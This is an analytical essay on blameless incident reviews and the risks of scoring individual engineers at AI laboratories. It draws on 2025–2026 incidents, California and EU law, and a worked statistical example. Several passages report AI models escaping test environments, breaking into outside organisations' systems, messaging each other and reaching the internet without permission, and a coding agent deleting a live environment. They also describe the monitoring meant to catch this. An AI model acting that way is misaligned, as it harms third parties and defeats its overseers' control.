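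The review could help the manager judge the engineer more fairly, since he would remember the missing test as well as the outage. But that works only if she explains herself fully, and she will be less willing to do so if she expects him to use her explanation when he judges her work. An airline can deal with this by having a gatekeeper speak to the pilot, but in a small software team, the people who need to understand the failure often include the engineer's manager.

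A review that excludes questions of fault also cannot identify the rare engineer who deliberately switched off a safety check to finish early. Google doesn't allow accusations in its reviews, so a company that follows the same practice and wants to hold that engineer accountable needs a separate inquiry with its own rules. The inquiry should not rely on what she said in the blameless review, because other engineers will then say less in later reviews.

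In a later chapter with the same title, Google says that, in its experience, a truly blameless culture produces more reliable systems. This is plausible, but Google has an interest in praising its own method, and a company that writes careful reviews probably does many other things well, which could also explain the reliability. No published study seems to have measured whether engineers disclose more when reviews are blameless.

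Software companies could test more easily than most employers whether blameless reviews encourage engineers to report problems, because their systems automatically log many outages and rolled-back releases. A company could check what share of these events engineers reported before anyone asked, and whether that share rose after it introduced the reviews. It could also introduce them in some teams before others, to avoid mistaking a general improvement in monitoring for greater candour.

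## AI laboratories: what is recorded and who has been blamed

AI laboratories keep many of the same automatic logs as other software companies, so they could build safety indicators on individual engineers. No laboratory appears to publish such an indicator, and no established news outlet appears to have reported one in internal use. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies rarely disclose how they judge their staff. For example, outsiders learned the details of Microsoft's security goals from an internal memo.

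Laboratories have been more open about their mistakes. In July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Their accounts give some idea of what they record about their engineers' work and whom they hold responsible when something goes wrong.

### Records that could become indicators

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. A faulty environment can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring, staff were building environments faster than the company could check them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It asked the "environment owners" to test and fix what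 they had built.

Anthropic mentions no score for owners, but a manager with a list of flags and a list of owners could easily produce one. The score would depend heavily on how many environments a person owned. If one environment in ten is faulty and the faults fall at random, an owner of 20 environments has an 88 per cent chance of at least one flag, compared with 19 per cent for an owner of two. The score would also partly reflect how fast the company was asking people to work.

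Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. If the company counted each reviewer's wrong dismissals, a reviewer could keep a perfect record by never dismissing a flag, and the owners of working environments would waste time checking them. The company chose to tighten the criteria that all reviewers use to dismiss a flag.

OpenAI's new alarm system will produce another set of records on individual staff. OpenAI announced much wider monitoring of its models' actions and written reasoning in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), after its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

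The system presumably logs who received each page and what they did. A manager could use the log to count slow responses or pauses that turned out to be unnecessary. Counting those pauses would be particularly harmful because it would give engineers a reason to let a suspicious experiment run. The nuclear industry had the same worry about an indicator that counted manual reactor shutdowns.

The table lists five kinds of record that a laboratory could turn into an indicator on individual engineers. None of the companies has described doing this.

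| Record | What a manager could count | What the count would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviews | Changes released without the required review | Whether a reviewer was available, or an emergency left no time |
| Access logs | Unusual use of restricted systems | Whether somebody had asked for the work |
| Evaluation records | Safety evaluations skipped, or started without the required checks | Who set the deadline |
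| Settings of test environments | Environments with unintended internet access | How many the person built, and what a partner had told them |
| Incident timelines | Days between noticing a problem and reporting it | When the person could have recognised that it mattered |

The first and third counts come closest to measuring conduct, because people often know when they are skipping a step. But they may have thought the shortcut was safe, and Marx would treat that as a reason for coaching. Code reviews also become harder to attribute to a person as AI agents write more of the code.

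The number of misconfigured environments attributed to each engineer is a poor safety indicator because serious cases are so rare. In July Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found that a model had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of them, fewer than one in 20,000. Almost every engineer would score zero, and anyone who had helped set up an evaluation that led to one of the six break-ins would stand out after a single misunderstanding.

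Late reports are hard to count fairly for a different reason. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents (models acting on their own) exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in began. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI does not say whether the team had tried to tell anyone. If it had, anyone who counted this as a late report would be blaming the people who spoke up for a delay that happened after they did so.

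### What laboratories measure already

The best-documented individual measure at a large AI developer concerns productivity. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Meta would include what employees achieved with AI in their performance reviews from 2026. This is a manager's judgement of results rather than a safety indicator, but it could lead employees to put less effort into safety checks, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts.

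Some thresholds at laboratories apply to whole teams. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its defences were falling behind, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before its members could return to their usual jobs, and most had done so by early summer. An engineer on a slow team might still have felt pressure from colleagues who wanted to go back, but no published figure identified individual engineers.

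### Whom the companies held responsible

Companies have given very different kinds of explanation for failures, from one employee's mistake to a weakness in the whole process.

| Company and date | Cause given | Who was identified | What the company changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | A change nobody had approved | An unnamed employee, described as formerly of OpenAI | Reversed the change |
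| xAI, May 2025 | An unauthorised change that bypassed review | Nobody | Published the chatbot's instructions; added checks and round-the-clock monitoring |
| Anthropic, July and August 2026 | A misunderstanding with a partner, weak checks and, increasingly, the models' own behaviour | The partner, Irregular, and Anthropic itself | Paused evaluations; added automatic blocking and rules for partners |
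| Meta, August 2026 | A partner's misconfiguration | Irregular | Promised a full retrospective |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The models' behaviour, software flaws and missed early signals | A team, on-call staff and incident leaders, by role only | Added isolation, monitoring, triggers for escalation and clearer authority to stop work |

**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to blaming a person. In February 2025, users noticed that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and who he said had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

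Babuschkin also said that the employee had thought the change would help. If so, the change was at-risk behaviour, not recklessness. Babuschkin didn't name the employee, but colleagues could probably work out which recent arrival from OpenAI he meant, and his remark about culture publicly criticised that person. The remark also didn't explain why one employee could change a public chatbot's instructions alone.

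Three months later, on 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had again made an "unauthorized modification" and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

This time the company announced changes to the process. VentureBeat quotes its promise to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could review every change. WSVN reported that it also promised checks to stop employees from altering the instructions without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team. These measures would have been just as useful in February. Newsday pointed out that xAI had now blamed its staff more than once.

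Someone who deliberately gets around a review may well have committed a wilful violation, which a just culture would allow xAI to punish. But xAI did not identify the employee, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the people involved. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone lost a job, or whether xAI first asked for an explanation.

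Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, does not name any employee. The company's models were taking part in simulated hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, the exercises had live internet access that neither knew about. Anthropic listed precautions that both had neglected, such as checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. It cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

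It then changed how it ran these tests. By the end of August it had built software to block a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also required partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. These measures still help if another engineer makes the same mistake.

Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which it found only in August.

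In the same assessment, Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it regretted making such strong claims so early. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

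If Anthropic had punished an engineer in July for leaving the connection open, it would have judged her share of the blame before it understood what the models had contributed. Its blameless approach therefore protected staff from a hasty judgement, at least in public. What happened in private reviews of their work is unknown.

Meta had a similar incident with the same partner. Its spokesperson attributed the access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses" (Willison, 2026), whereas Anthropic had described its own incident as a misunderstanding between two companies. Meta was still investigating at the time, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and promised a full retrospective once it had "all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

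Meta may have been right about the cause, since Irregular built and ran such tests for several laboratories. But a company that relies on a partner's settings can still decide whether to check them. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) rejected the explanation in a letter about the incident, calling misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

Blaming a contractor can also affect individuals. Irregular's staff presumably know which of them configured the tests. A laboratory can excuse its own engineers under a blameless policy and still end a contract, and the contractor's engineers could then lose their jobs without any finding about what they did.

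OpenAI gave the most detailed account of its staff's decisions. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in the company's research network. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were passing messages to one another. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

With hindsight that was a mistake, though not necessarily a blameworthy one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff might well pass the substitution test, since they were looking at odd network activity from an evaluation designed to test hacking. OpenAI has not published enough about what they knew to settle whether they were to blame.

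The company identified these people only by role. That conceals them from the public but not from colleagues, who could look up who was on call on 27 June.

OpenAI's main remedy reduces how much depends on one person's judgement. In June an engineer had to judge whether a run was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, an engineer must pause a run unless she can show that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining which kinds of model behaviour require escalation and who may halt work. Crossing one of these behaviour thresholds leads to a response to the model. However, a clear rule makes it easier to record who broke it, so a manager could later count the engineers who took more than 30 minutes.

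### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). No safety indicator seems to have been involved. The case matters because it involves named people and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

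OpenAI defended firing the three safety researchers in a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and denied that the researchers' safety concerns played any part. It also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of "good-faith mistakes", a policy close to just culture.

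The researchers dispute that the inquiry was fair. In *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni understood the company to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the three had accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

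Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping an employment case private. But if Korbak's account is right, he was never told the details of the charge and so could not answer it, which makes the investigation a weak basis for a finding about his conduct.

Wang argued that the dismissals would discourage remaining staff from raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. Even a fair dismissal could have this effect, as apparently happened among security staff at the Palisades nuclear plant. Engineers who distrust their employer's reasons for a dismissal will also distrust its assurances about a safety score.

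David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned at about the same time and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", which suggests that the distrust is wider. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that the problem lies in culture as well as in rules and laws. This is one former employee's judgement, though he held a senior role.

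### California's protection for people who report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who disclose serious dangers. The protection has several conditions:

- The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds ordinary training environments may not qualify.
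- She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- She must tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, somebody with authority over her, or a colleague covered by the Act who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

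Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. METR is not on the list of recipients, so a researcher's conversations with it would not qualify for this protection on their own, though a concern the researcher raised with a manager might.

Suppose an engineer never discloses anything. Her laboratory counts misconfigured environments and attributes six to her, and she loses her bonus because the threshold is five. SB 53 does not protect her, because the company punished her for the count and not for a disclosure. The Act does not require anyone to ask how many environments she built or why the six were faulty.

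An engineer who reports her own mistake is only slightly better off. Most misconfigurations are far too minor to suggest a catastrophic risk. Even if her mistake did suggest one, the company could argue it was punishing the mistake and not the report. European aviation law protects the contents of occurrence reports, but SB 53 has no equivalent protection.

An individual indicator could weaken the protection that SB 53 gives. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to a penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. The company could cite her score as such a reason. For example, an engineer who raised a concern in May and lost her bonus in June might learn that she had also crossed the threshold for flagged environments. The company would have a strong case if it had penalised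 everybody above the threshold, but a much weaker one if it had looked up her score only after she complained.

California's SB 53 may not survive in its present form. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. He says it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, and would cancel most of SB 53. He does not discuss what would happen to the law's protection for employees.

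### Europe: risk culture and systems that score workers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than SB 53 in describing a healthy workplace. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

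The safety chapter commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples. Staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys should show that they feel comfortable raising concerns. The company should remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year. These indicators describe how an organisation behaves, much like those the American nuclear industry suggested for detecting a punitive workplace.

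The code also rules out retaliation, including "negative evaluations", demotion and dismissal, against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This would protect an engineer whose manager lowered her rating because she had gone to the authorities, but not one whose rating was lowered because of her count of flagged environments. An employer might even defend using the count by citing another of the code's examples, which says that signatories should set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.

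The AI Act classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, along with those used to decide promotion or dismissal. A laboratory that used a language model in Europe to rate its engineers' carefulness from their logs would probably fall under this rule. A spreadsheet that adds up flagged environments probably would not, because the Act does not treat a simple calculation with rules set by people as an AI system.

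The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From then on, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign competent people to oversee it. A worker significantly affected by a decision based on its output will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role.

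An engineer could use that explanation to show that the system had confused her environments with a colleague's, or had not accounted for how many she built. But the employer could explain the score accurately and still cut her pay because of it. The Act regulates how the system produces the score and how people supervise it, but does not require a separate finding about her conduct before the employer penalizes her.

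## A worked example: setting a threshold in a laboratory of 400 engineers

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose a laboratory employs 400 engineers who launch training runs and evaluations. Software flags an event whenever one of them skips a required check, merges code without review or leaves a test environment connected to the internet. Each engineer averages two flagged events a quarter, and the safety team opens an inquiry into anyone with five or more.

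### How many engineers cross by chance

Even if all 400 engineers are equally careful and do the same amount of work, their counts will differ, because events happen irregularly. If events occur independently and at a steady average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of two events per engineer, the probability of exactly k events is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!. The probabilities are 13.5 per cent for no events, 27.1 for one, 27.1 for two, 18.0 for three, 9.0 for four and 5.3 for five or more.

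About 21 engineers therefore cross the threshold each quarter through bad luck alone. An engineer's chance of staying below it for four quarters running is 0.947⁴, or about 80.5 per cent, so about 78 engineers will face at least one inquiry in a year despite being as careful as their colleagues.

In practice, engineers' rates would differ. Suppose 20 of the 400 average four events a quarter, double the usual rate. Each of them has a 37 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, so about 7 do, along with about 20 of the other 380. Only about 27 per cent of the flagged engineers then have a higher underlying rate. Even for those seven, the cause may be a bad tool or poor training.

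The obvious response is to raise the threshold, or to wait for more data.

| Threshold | Ordinary engineers who cross (of 380) | Higher-rate engineers who cross (of 20) | Share of flags that point to a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more in a quarter | 20 | 7 | 27% |
| 6 or more in a quarter | 6 | 4 | 41% |
| 7 or more in a quarter | 2 | 2 | 56% |
| 15 or more in a year | 7 | 13 | 66% |

With a threshold of seven events a quarter, slightly more than half of the flags are correct, but the laboratory misses 18 of the 20 people it was looking for. A yearly count does better on both measures because chance variation averages out over a longer period. However, a real problem may continue for a year before the laboratory flags the engineer.

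Surgery has faced the same difficulty. The National Health Service in England began publishing individual surgeons' death rates in June 2013. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated how often such figures would reveal a bad surgeon. For bowel cancer operations, the typical surgeon had 55 cases in three years, and 3 per cent of patients died within 90 days. A surgeon whose true death rate was 9 per cent had about a 20 per cent chance of crossing the upper limit, while an average surgeon had a 2.5 per cent chance of crossing it by luck. A 90 per cent chance of detection would require more than 200 cases. Deaths after thyroid operations are so rare that a whole career would probably be too short to detect a surgeon with five times the average rate.

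A stricter limit wrongly flags fewer surgeons but makes it even harder to detect those with high death rates. According to *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, if only one average surgeon in a thousand should cross the limit by chance, a surgeon who does 50 operations a year will stand out only if their death rate is more than five times the average.

The problem can also be described as low reliability, where reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites an analysis of 2,724 physicians in Illinois that found a median reliability of 0.1. The figure for one quarter's count in the invented laboratory is about 0.08. Harrison and colleagues warn that a score within the normal range is poor evidence that a surgeon's work is sound, and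 the same is therefore true for engineers.

### Dividing by exposure

The 20 engineers with double the rate might be doing double the work. Suppose the usual engineer launches 100 runs a quarter. A colleague who launches 200 with the same care will average four events, and has the same 37 per cent chance of an inquiry as someone who launches 100 and makes mistakes twice as often. Their records look the same until the safety team divides each event count by the number of runs, which gives two events per 100 runs for the busy engineer and four for the error-prone one.

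Dividing events by runs creates a smaller problem. If the threshold becomes five events per 100 runs, the engineer with 200 runs needs ten events to reach it, which has a probability of 0.8 per cent. An equally careful colleague with 50 runs needs only three, which has a probability of 8 per cent. People who do little risky work would dominate the list, because one unlucky week can push their rate over the threshold.

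It is better to set a separate limit for each amount of work, so that everyone has about the same small chance of going over it by luck. Limits of four events for 50 runs, five for 100 and eight for 200 would keep that chance at roughly 5 per cent or below. Engineers with very few runs should have no limit, just as the American nuclear regulator does not calculate a scram rate for a reactor that has hardly run.

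Differences in exposure can be far larger than twofold. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he* (2026) reports that Cherny sometimes manages tens of thousands of AI agents at once. If each agent's actions counted towards its manager's score, no fixed threshold could suit both him and an engineer who runs three. Some runs are also more dangerous than others. An engineer who tests models' hacking skills will collect more serious flags than one who tests their grammar, and the laboratory presumably wants its most careful people on the hacking tests.

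Exposure also grows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the real gain is smaller. But if output in the invented laboratory only doubled, and flagged events doubled with it, nearly 150 of the 400 engineers would cross the old threshold every quarter, though nobody had become less careful.

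### Why punishment seems to work

The 21 ordinary engineers who crossed the threshold by chance averaged 5.4 events that quarter. In the next quarter they will average two, whether or not anyone intervenes, because their underlying rate was always two. About 20 of the 21 will be back below the threshold.

A manager who had reprimanded all 21 would see their events fall by 63 per cent. If he had also praised the 54 or so engineers who had no events, he would see their average rise from zero to two. He could easily conclude that reprimands make people careful and praise makes them complacent, even though neither had affected the number of events.

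Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* uses the example of flight instructors to show how people misread chance. The instructors praised trainees after good landings and scolded them after poor ones, then noticed that the next landing tended to be worse after praise and better after scolding. They reached the "erroneous and potentially harmful conclusion that punishment is more effective than reward" (quoted in Decision Science News).

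The same fall would follow a friendly phone call, so defenders of a non-punitive programme can't cite it as evidence either. To learn whether the calls help, the laboratory could pick half the flagged engineers at random, call them at once and call the others a quarter later. It would have to leave out anyone whose events looked dangerous. Even with everyone included, at about 27 flags a quarter it would need more than two years to have a good chance of detecting a 25% improvement. Few managers will wait that long when the raw figures already seem to show that their approach works.

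### Whose event is an agent's error?

The example so far assigns each event to one engineer, which is increasingly unrealistic because AI agents now do much of the work. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing. It also admits that its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps. If a company can't always tell whether a person or a model wrote a line, it will struggle to decide who was responsible for a mistake in it.

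In December 2025, Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which led to a 13-hour disruption of a cloud service, according to Financial Times sources cited in Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool could have had the same problem.

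At least four people or groups played a part in the outage. An engineer let the agent proceed. Somebody had given that engineer broader permissions than the company expected. Whoever set the rules for production systems had not required a second person to approve every change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders wanted engineers to use such tools and closely tracked progress towards a goal of 80 per cent weekly use. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", which blames an employee, but its remedy changed the system. PC Gamer's *The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention* quotes Amazon's announcement that it would require peer review for access to production.

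The laboratory could also count events against reviewers. After further outages, Amazon required a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Suppose the invented laboratory did the same, with 40 senior engineers approving everything, and counted each event against whoever approved it. Each reviewer would average about 20 of the 800 events a quarter, and nearly all 40 would cross the threshold. If the laboratory instead counted the same events against whoever had launched the agent, about 21 people would cross it, even though everyone had behaved the same way in both cases.

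Agents also break the assumption that events are independent. A person who misreads an instruction usually makes one mistake, but an agent may repeat it until somebody notices. If every mistake produced five flagged events, and engineers still averaged two events each, a single mistake would be enough to cross the threshold, and about 132 engineers would cross it every quarter. The safety team should therefore count the five events as one, because they share a cause, and set a new threshold for the new count.

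Commentators disagree about how much responsibility a person keeps for an AI agent's actions. *Don't Blame the Bot* (Trent, 2026) argues that an agent cannot be fired or answer to a regulator, and that a human always created the conditions for what it did. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) replies, in effect, that approving the steps is different from approving the result. A user may click "yes" to 47 operations that each look reasonable without ever seeing their combined result.

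Trent is right that a company cannot pass the blame to its software, but his argument only establishes that some human is responsible, and an individual indicator requires knowing which one. Boris Cherny took the opposite view after a release mistake exposed more than 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source. "It's never an individual's fault", he wrote, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, and he blamed a manual step that the team should have automated. That is a sensible starting assumption, but as a rule it would excuse even an engineer who knowingly told an agent to ignore a safety check.

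The laboratory should record an agent's error against the run, along with who gave the instruction, who set the permissions and who approved the change. It should add the error to a person's count only if that person made a decision that could have prevented it.

### Seven ways the indicator could become punitive

Even a correctly calculated indicator can be used to punish engineers. Much depends on who sees it and what they can do with it, so each condition below has its own test.

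**Line managers see the names.** If the 400 engineers work in teams of ten, 42 per cent of managers will see at least one name in a given quarter and nearly nine in ten will within a year, even if all the engineers are equally careful. Those managers also write performance reviews, and they can't forget what they have read. At Shanghai Airlines, Fan compared access to names to a room with one open window, because managers would only look out of it and never at what was happening inside the room. Rosenkrans reports that this argument helped Fan win senior managers' support.

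Managers have a good reason to want individual indicators, since they assign the work and can lighten an exhausted engineer's load the next day. In a small team, they may already know who is exhausted. The laboratory could instead send them patterns for groups of 50 or more, such as "most skipped checks happen on Fridays before a release", and let each engineer choose whether to involve her own manager. Grouping protects anonymity less than it seems to when the whole office has been discussing one person's mistake.

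**Scores affect pay or ranking.** If pay depended on the count, engineers would do less of the safety work that nobody counts, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. A ranking would also be nearly meaningless, since one quarter's counts barely predict the next quarter's. ICAO's *Focused Discussion* (2024), a paper written with Boeing for a regional safety meeting, claims that when airlines penalised firm landings, landings became longer and the risk of running off the runway rose. In Boeing's data on 570,000 flights, 99.97 per cent of landings were below the load at which the aircraft needs an inspection. The paper advises airlines not to use that load in scoring pilots.

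It gives no measurements of the longer landings, and its wording changes from "has led to" in the summary to "may lead to" in the discussion. Microsoft linked pay to security because preventive work otherwise goes unrewarded, and that reason applies to laboratories too. A manager can reward safety work he has examined, such as a well-designed test, while the personal counts stay out of the review system.

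Suppose one flagged event in 200 leads to serious harm, depending on what a model happens to do next. That is four of the 800 events in a quarter. If the laboratory bases penalties on harm, four engineers will be punished for mistakes that others made without being punished, as nurses were under the Dallas points table. Engineers would also have the strongest reason to hide the events that the laboratory most needs to understand.

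Yet a laboratory can't treat a model's escape like a missing form. The public would rightly object, and a severe outcome often reveals a hazard that minor ones don't. The laboratory should therefore use severity to decide how quickly and thoroughly to investigate and how many people to assign, but base any consequences for the engineer on what she knew and chose. This safeguard will be hardest to keep when politicians are asking who was responsible.

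**Nobody independent holds the names.** If the safety team reports to the head of research, he can ask for an engineer's name and its members will find it hard to refuse. Horizon Air had union gatekeepers and an outside company handling the data, yet according to Gates, the union alleged that managers' messages had "admonished, embarrassed and misled" pilots. Whichever side was right, a gatekeeper needs the power to refuse and somebody to appeal to when management insists.

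AI laboratories mostly have no equivalent of a pilots' union to choose the person who holds the engineers' names. Engineers could instead elect the holder for a fixed term, and the holder could have the right to take any demand for a name to the board or an outside auditor. An independent holder may still protect a friend or miss a danger that a specialist would recognise, so someone from outside the laboratory could check a sample of closed inquiries without seeing the names.

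**Security investigators use the same logs.** The records that show a skipped check also show who opened which file, and investigators need that information to protect the laboratory's models from theft. An investigator looking for a leak may come across an engineer's flagged events and pass them to the engineer's manager without the knowledge of the person who holds the names. Engineers who suspect this happens will explain less during an inquiry.

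The nearest public case concerns staff records, not safety data. SkyWest, an American regional airline, cites its computer logs in a lawsuit accusing two former pilots of collecting colleagues' contact details. AVweb's *SkyWest Sues Former Pilots Over Alleged Data Access* reports that both deny wrongdoing and say they were helping to organise a union. The article mentions no court ruling, but the case illustrates how an employer can go back through months of ordinary logs once it has a reason to investigate someone.

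A complete ban on access to the logs could protect a thief, so investigators could request specific raw logs if they put their suspicion in writing and obtained a second approval. Every search would be recorded. Investigators would never receive individual engineers' counts or what engineers said in inquiries. If they happened to find an ordinary safety lapse, they would report it to whoever holds the names. A forged approval or deliberate sabotage would lead to a formal investigation.

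**Self-reports count against the reporter.** Suppose software detects half of the flagged events and engineers report the rest themselves. If reports add to the count, an engineer can halve her score by staying silent. If everyone did this, the average recorded count would fall from two to one, and the number of engineers who cross the threshold would fall from 21 a quarter to one or two. The recorded figures would improve because the laboratory would learn of only about half as many events.

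AVweb's *Voluntary Error Reporting Dropped* describes part of the dispute at American Airlines as a complaint by pilots that they were punished for lapses they had reported themselves. But if self-reports never had consequences, an engineer could skip every check and avoid punishment by confessing each time. The laboratory should leave prompt self-reports out of the personal count but still use them to find hazards. It should also keep the right to investigate an engineer's conduct if independent evidence suggests that it was reckless. An engineer who reports the same shortcut every week should get a recorded warning.

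A laboratory can change the rules after it has collected the data. Suppose a new research director lowers the threshold from five events to four and applies it to last quarter. The number of ordinary engineers who crossed the threshold rises from about 21 to about 57, so about 36 people who had done nothing wrong under the old rule are now over the limit. After that, engineers are unlikely to believe any promise about how the laboratory will use today's data.

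A case at the Indian airline Akasa Air illustrates the danger, although there an outside regulator reopened the matter. One of the airline's Boeing 737s bounced after a hard touchdown at Bengaluru in March 2024. The airline closed the matter with counselling, but the regulator then found it during an audit and demanded an explanation, according to ch-aviation. The Week's *DGCA takes action against senior Akasa Air pilot for lapses* (2025) reports that the regulator withdrew the pilot's approval to act as a training captain and ordered at least two hours in a simulator.

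The regulator may well have been right that counselling was not enough, particularly for somebody who trained others. Laboratories will also need to revise their rules as agents change the work. They can consult engineers before setting each new threshold, apply it only to data collected afterwards, and delete the link between the data and engineers' names after a fixed time. The laboratory should tell its staff at the start that no internal promise would bind a regulator or a court.

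### The design these tests favour, and its price

Put together, the safeguards give a fairly modest system:

1. An analyst removes false detections, merges repeats of one cause and leaves out prompt self-reports.
2. Software keeps a count for each engineer under a code number, with a limit that depends on how much risky work she did.
3. When somebody crosses the limit, an elected holder of the names calls her and asks about deadlines, tools and what the agents were told to do.
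4. Managers learn about patterns across large groups, and security staff get raw logs only for a stated suspicion.
5. Any penalty requires a separate inquiry into conduct, in which the engineer sees the evidence and can answer it.

The laboratory would respond to rare disasters by investigating the whole system, and would not keep a count for each engineer. Harrison and colleagues similarly recommend analysing infrequent deaths mainly at the hospital level and monitoring common, meaningful outcomes for individual surgeons. They also prefer continuous monitoring to occasional snapshots, and accept that continuous monitoring leads to more reviews of surgeons who are doing nothing wrong.

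Under the original assumptions, the invented laboratory would hold about 27 inquiries a quarter, some 20 of them into ordinary engineers. At six hours each, the inquiries would take about 160 hours, or a month of one person's time. That much time is acceptable as long as an inquiry is harmless to the person who faces it. If colleagues come to see the holder's call as a mark against somebody, the system will damage the reputations of some 20 ordinary engineers a quarter.

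A more serious drawback is that the laboratory detects reckless conduct more slowly. Suppose one of the 20 higher-rate engineers is reckless. With a 37 per cent chance of crossing the threshold each quarter, she will take 2.7 quarters on average, or about eight months, and has a 16 per cent chance of going a whole year unnoticed. If the laboratory warns her after the first crossing and acts only after a second, the average wait is about 16 months. A manager who could see every name and every event might have noticed her in weeks, but might also have wrongly singled out several careful colleagues.

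Leaving out self-reports lengthens the wait further, because it removes some of the evidence. A person who does one reckless thing a year will probably never cross a threshold of five.

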